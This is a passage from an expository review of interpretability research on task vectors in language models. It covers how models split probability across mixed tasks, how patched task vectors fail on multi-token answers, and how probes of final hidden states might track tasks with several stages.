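A single state can also reflect more than one task. In *Everything Everywhere All at Once* (2024), Xiong, Cai and colleagues gave models prompts that mixed examples of several tasks. One prompt contained addition problems answered in digits, English, French or Spanish, with 20 examples of each. For the query "91 + 83", Llama-3 70B gave the correct answer a probability of 52% in digits, 13% in English, 11% in French and 22% in Spanish. The mix of examples alone would suggest 25% each. GPT-3.5 and Qwen-1.5 72B also divided their probability between tasks.

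Models can split probability between the answers to two tasks without being trained on prompts that mix tasks. A small GPT-2 trained on only one task per prompt, such as copying the second character of a string, gave each task's answer about half the probability when half the examples in the prompt came from each task.

Xiong and colleagues then extracted task vectors from mixed prompts in Llama-3 8B. A prompt with examples of two tasks gave a vector roughly on the line between the vectors for those tasks, although the plot used axes chosen to separate the tasks. Patching in a weighted average of two task vectors only partly reproduced the effect of a mixed prompt. It made both answers likely, but it also raised the probability of irrelevant answers, and the probabilities followed the weights less closely than they followed the mix of examples.

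*Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* later made the idea more precise in small transformers. It found weights that matched the probability of each task, and changing these weights moved the model's predictions towards the corresponding mixture.

Identifying the separate tasks in a mixture is harder. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) tested GoalScope, a method that describes in words the task a prompt sets. On prompts that required two rules in succession, it named at least one rule in 21.0% of its descriptions and rarely named both. On mixed prompts, it almost never listed all the candidate tasks.

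The mixture seldom lasts beyond one token. Once the model has produced the first token of the French answer, it usually continues in French. Xiong and colleagues call this generation collapse. The final hidden state before the first token may reflect four tasks, but the next one mainly reflects the task that the first token belongs to.

### Three thousand tasks

Tikhonov, Oseledets and Tutubalina (2025), in *One Task Vector is not Enough*, tried a much wider range of tasks than the usual one-word mappings. Their dataset, QuiteAFew, has 3,096 tasks, including classifying topics, rewriting sentences and generating text. The tasks are based on instructions from Alpaca, a collection used to train chat models, and each has 30 input-output pairs written by larger language models.

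Using Hendel and colleagues' method with seven examples, they patched task vectors into Llama-3-8B and let the model write a full answer. A language model then marked each answer out of 10 for correctness and for format (whether it was the right type of answer). Patching worked best at about layer 15 of 32, but even there the average mark for correctness was below 3. Marks for format were higher. The patched model might name a category, for example, but the wrong one.

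| Task | Input | Answer with the vector | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify a topic | World Cup football results | Sports | Correct |
| Make a sentence imperative | It's crucial to save water. | Save water. | Correct |
| Translate into French | A sentence about a novel | A French sentence | Nearly correct |
| Sort items by type | Banana, Pen, Shark | The same items in various orders | Failed |
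| Label parts of speech | We love to travel in the summer. | The same sentence | Failed |

The model did all five tasks at least fairly well with the examples in its prompt. Length alone doesn't explain the failures, because the French answer was a whole sentence. Translation requires the same operation at every step, and once the answer has begun in French, the words already written help the model continue in French. To label parts of speech, the model has to alternate between copying a word and classifying it. This difference may explain some of the failures, but not all of them, and the evidence is a few published examples.

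Tikhonov and colleagues examined one such task. The model read a description of a car and had to write its colour, city and model name in JSON, as in {"color":"red","city":"Sydney","model":"Cullinan"}. They compared inserting one vector at the arrow with inserting a separate vector at each step, taken from the matching point in an example answer. For instance, the state at the colon before "green" in the example replaced the state at the colon before the new car's colour. The table gives the average probability of the right token over 100 cars.

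| Next token | No vector | One vector at the arrow | A vector for each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| "color" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.81 |
| The car's colour | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.61 |
| "city" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.74 |
| The car's city | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| "model" | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| The car's model | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.83 |

The results for the labels are weaker evidence than those for the values, because "Color" is also the next word in the example, so the patch could have just transferred that word. The new car usually has a different colour from the one in the example, and the state before "green" made the model look up the new car's colour, as a task vector for that step should.

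Tikhonov and colleagues conclude that a single vector may not hold all the information a complex task needs. The model could also have had more information at the arrow than the patch could transfer, as may have happened with the counting tasks of Li and colleagues. Using a separate vector for each step also gave six chances to correct the model instead of one. Still, the model has little need to store the whole form at the arrow, since it can attend to the examples again before writing each part.

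### Final hidden states in a long answer

A model that writes a 200-token answer computes 200 final hidden states, and each has to determine only the next token. Suppose one task turns car descriptions into JSON and another does the same for hotels, and both outputs include a city. The final state just before the city must make city names likely in both tasks, while the state just before the car's colour must make colours likely. The two states before the city could easily be closer to each other than the city and colour states for the same car. A plot of all the states would then group them by the field about to be written instead of by task.

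The choice of token therefore matters much more than for one-word answers. A researcher could compare different tasks at the same step, such as the first token of the answer, or record at which steps of each answer a probe can identify the task. Averaging the states over the whole answer would reduce the effect of individual steps, but the average would also reflect the subject and vocabulary of the text.

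Some instructions, such as writing in French or in a formal style, should be easier to track because they apply to every token. *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* (2025) trained vectors to produce a general behavior in multi-token answers and reported promising results. It also found that a vector trained for one task helped with another only to the extent that the two tasks shared answer labels, so even trained vectors depend heavily on the answer vocabulary.

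Tasks with separate stages are a harder case. Suppose a model must translate a list into French and then count the words that begin with a vowel. While translating, it produces the same tokens as it would if the prompt asked only for the translation. A fair test would compare the final hidden states for the two prompts at those tokens. If a probe could tell the states apart on new lists and wordings, they would contain information about the upcoming count. If it could not, the model might still retrieve the counting instruction from the prompt when it finishes translating, so a monitor that reads only the current final state could miss the later stage.
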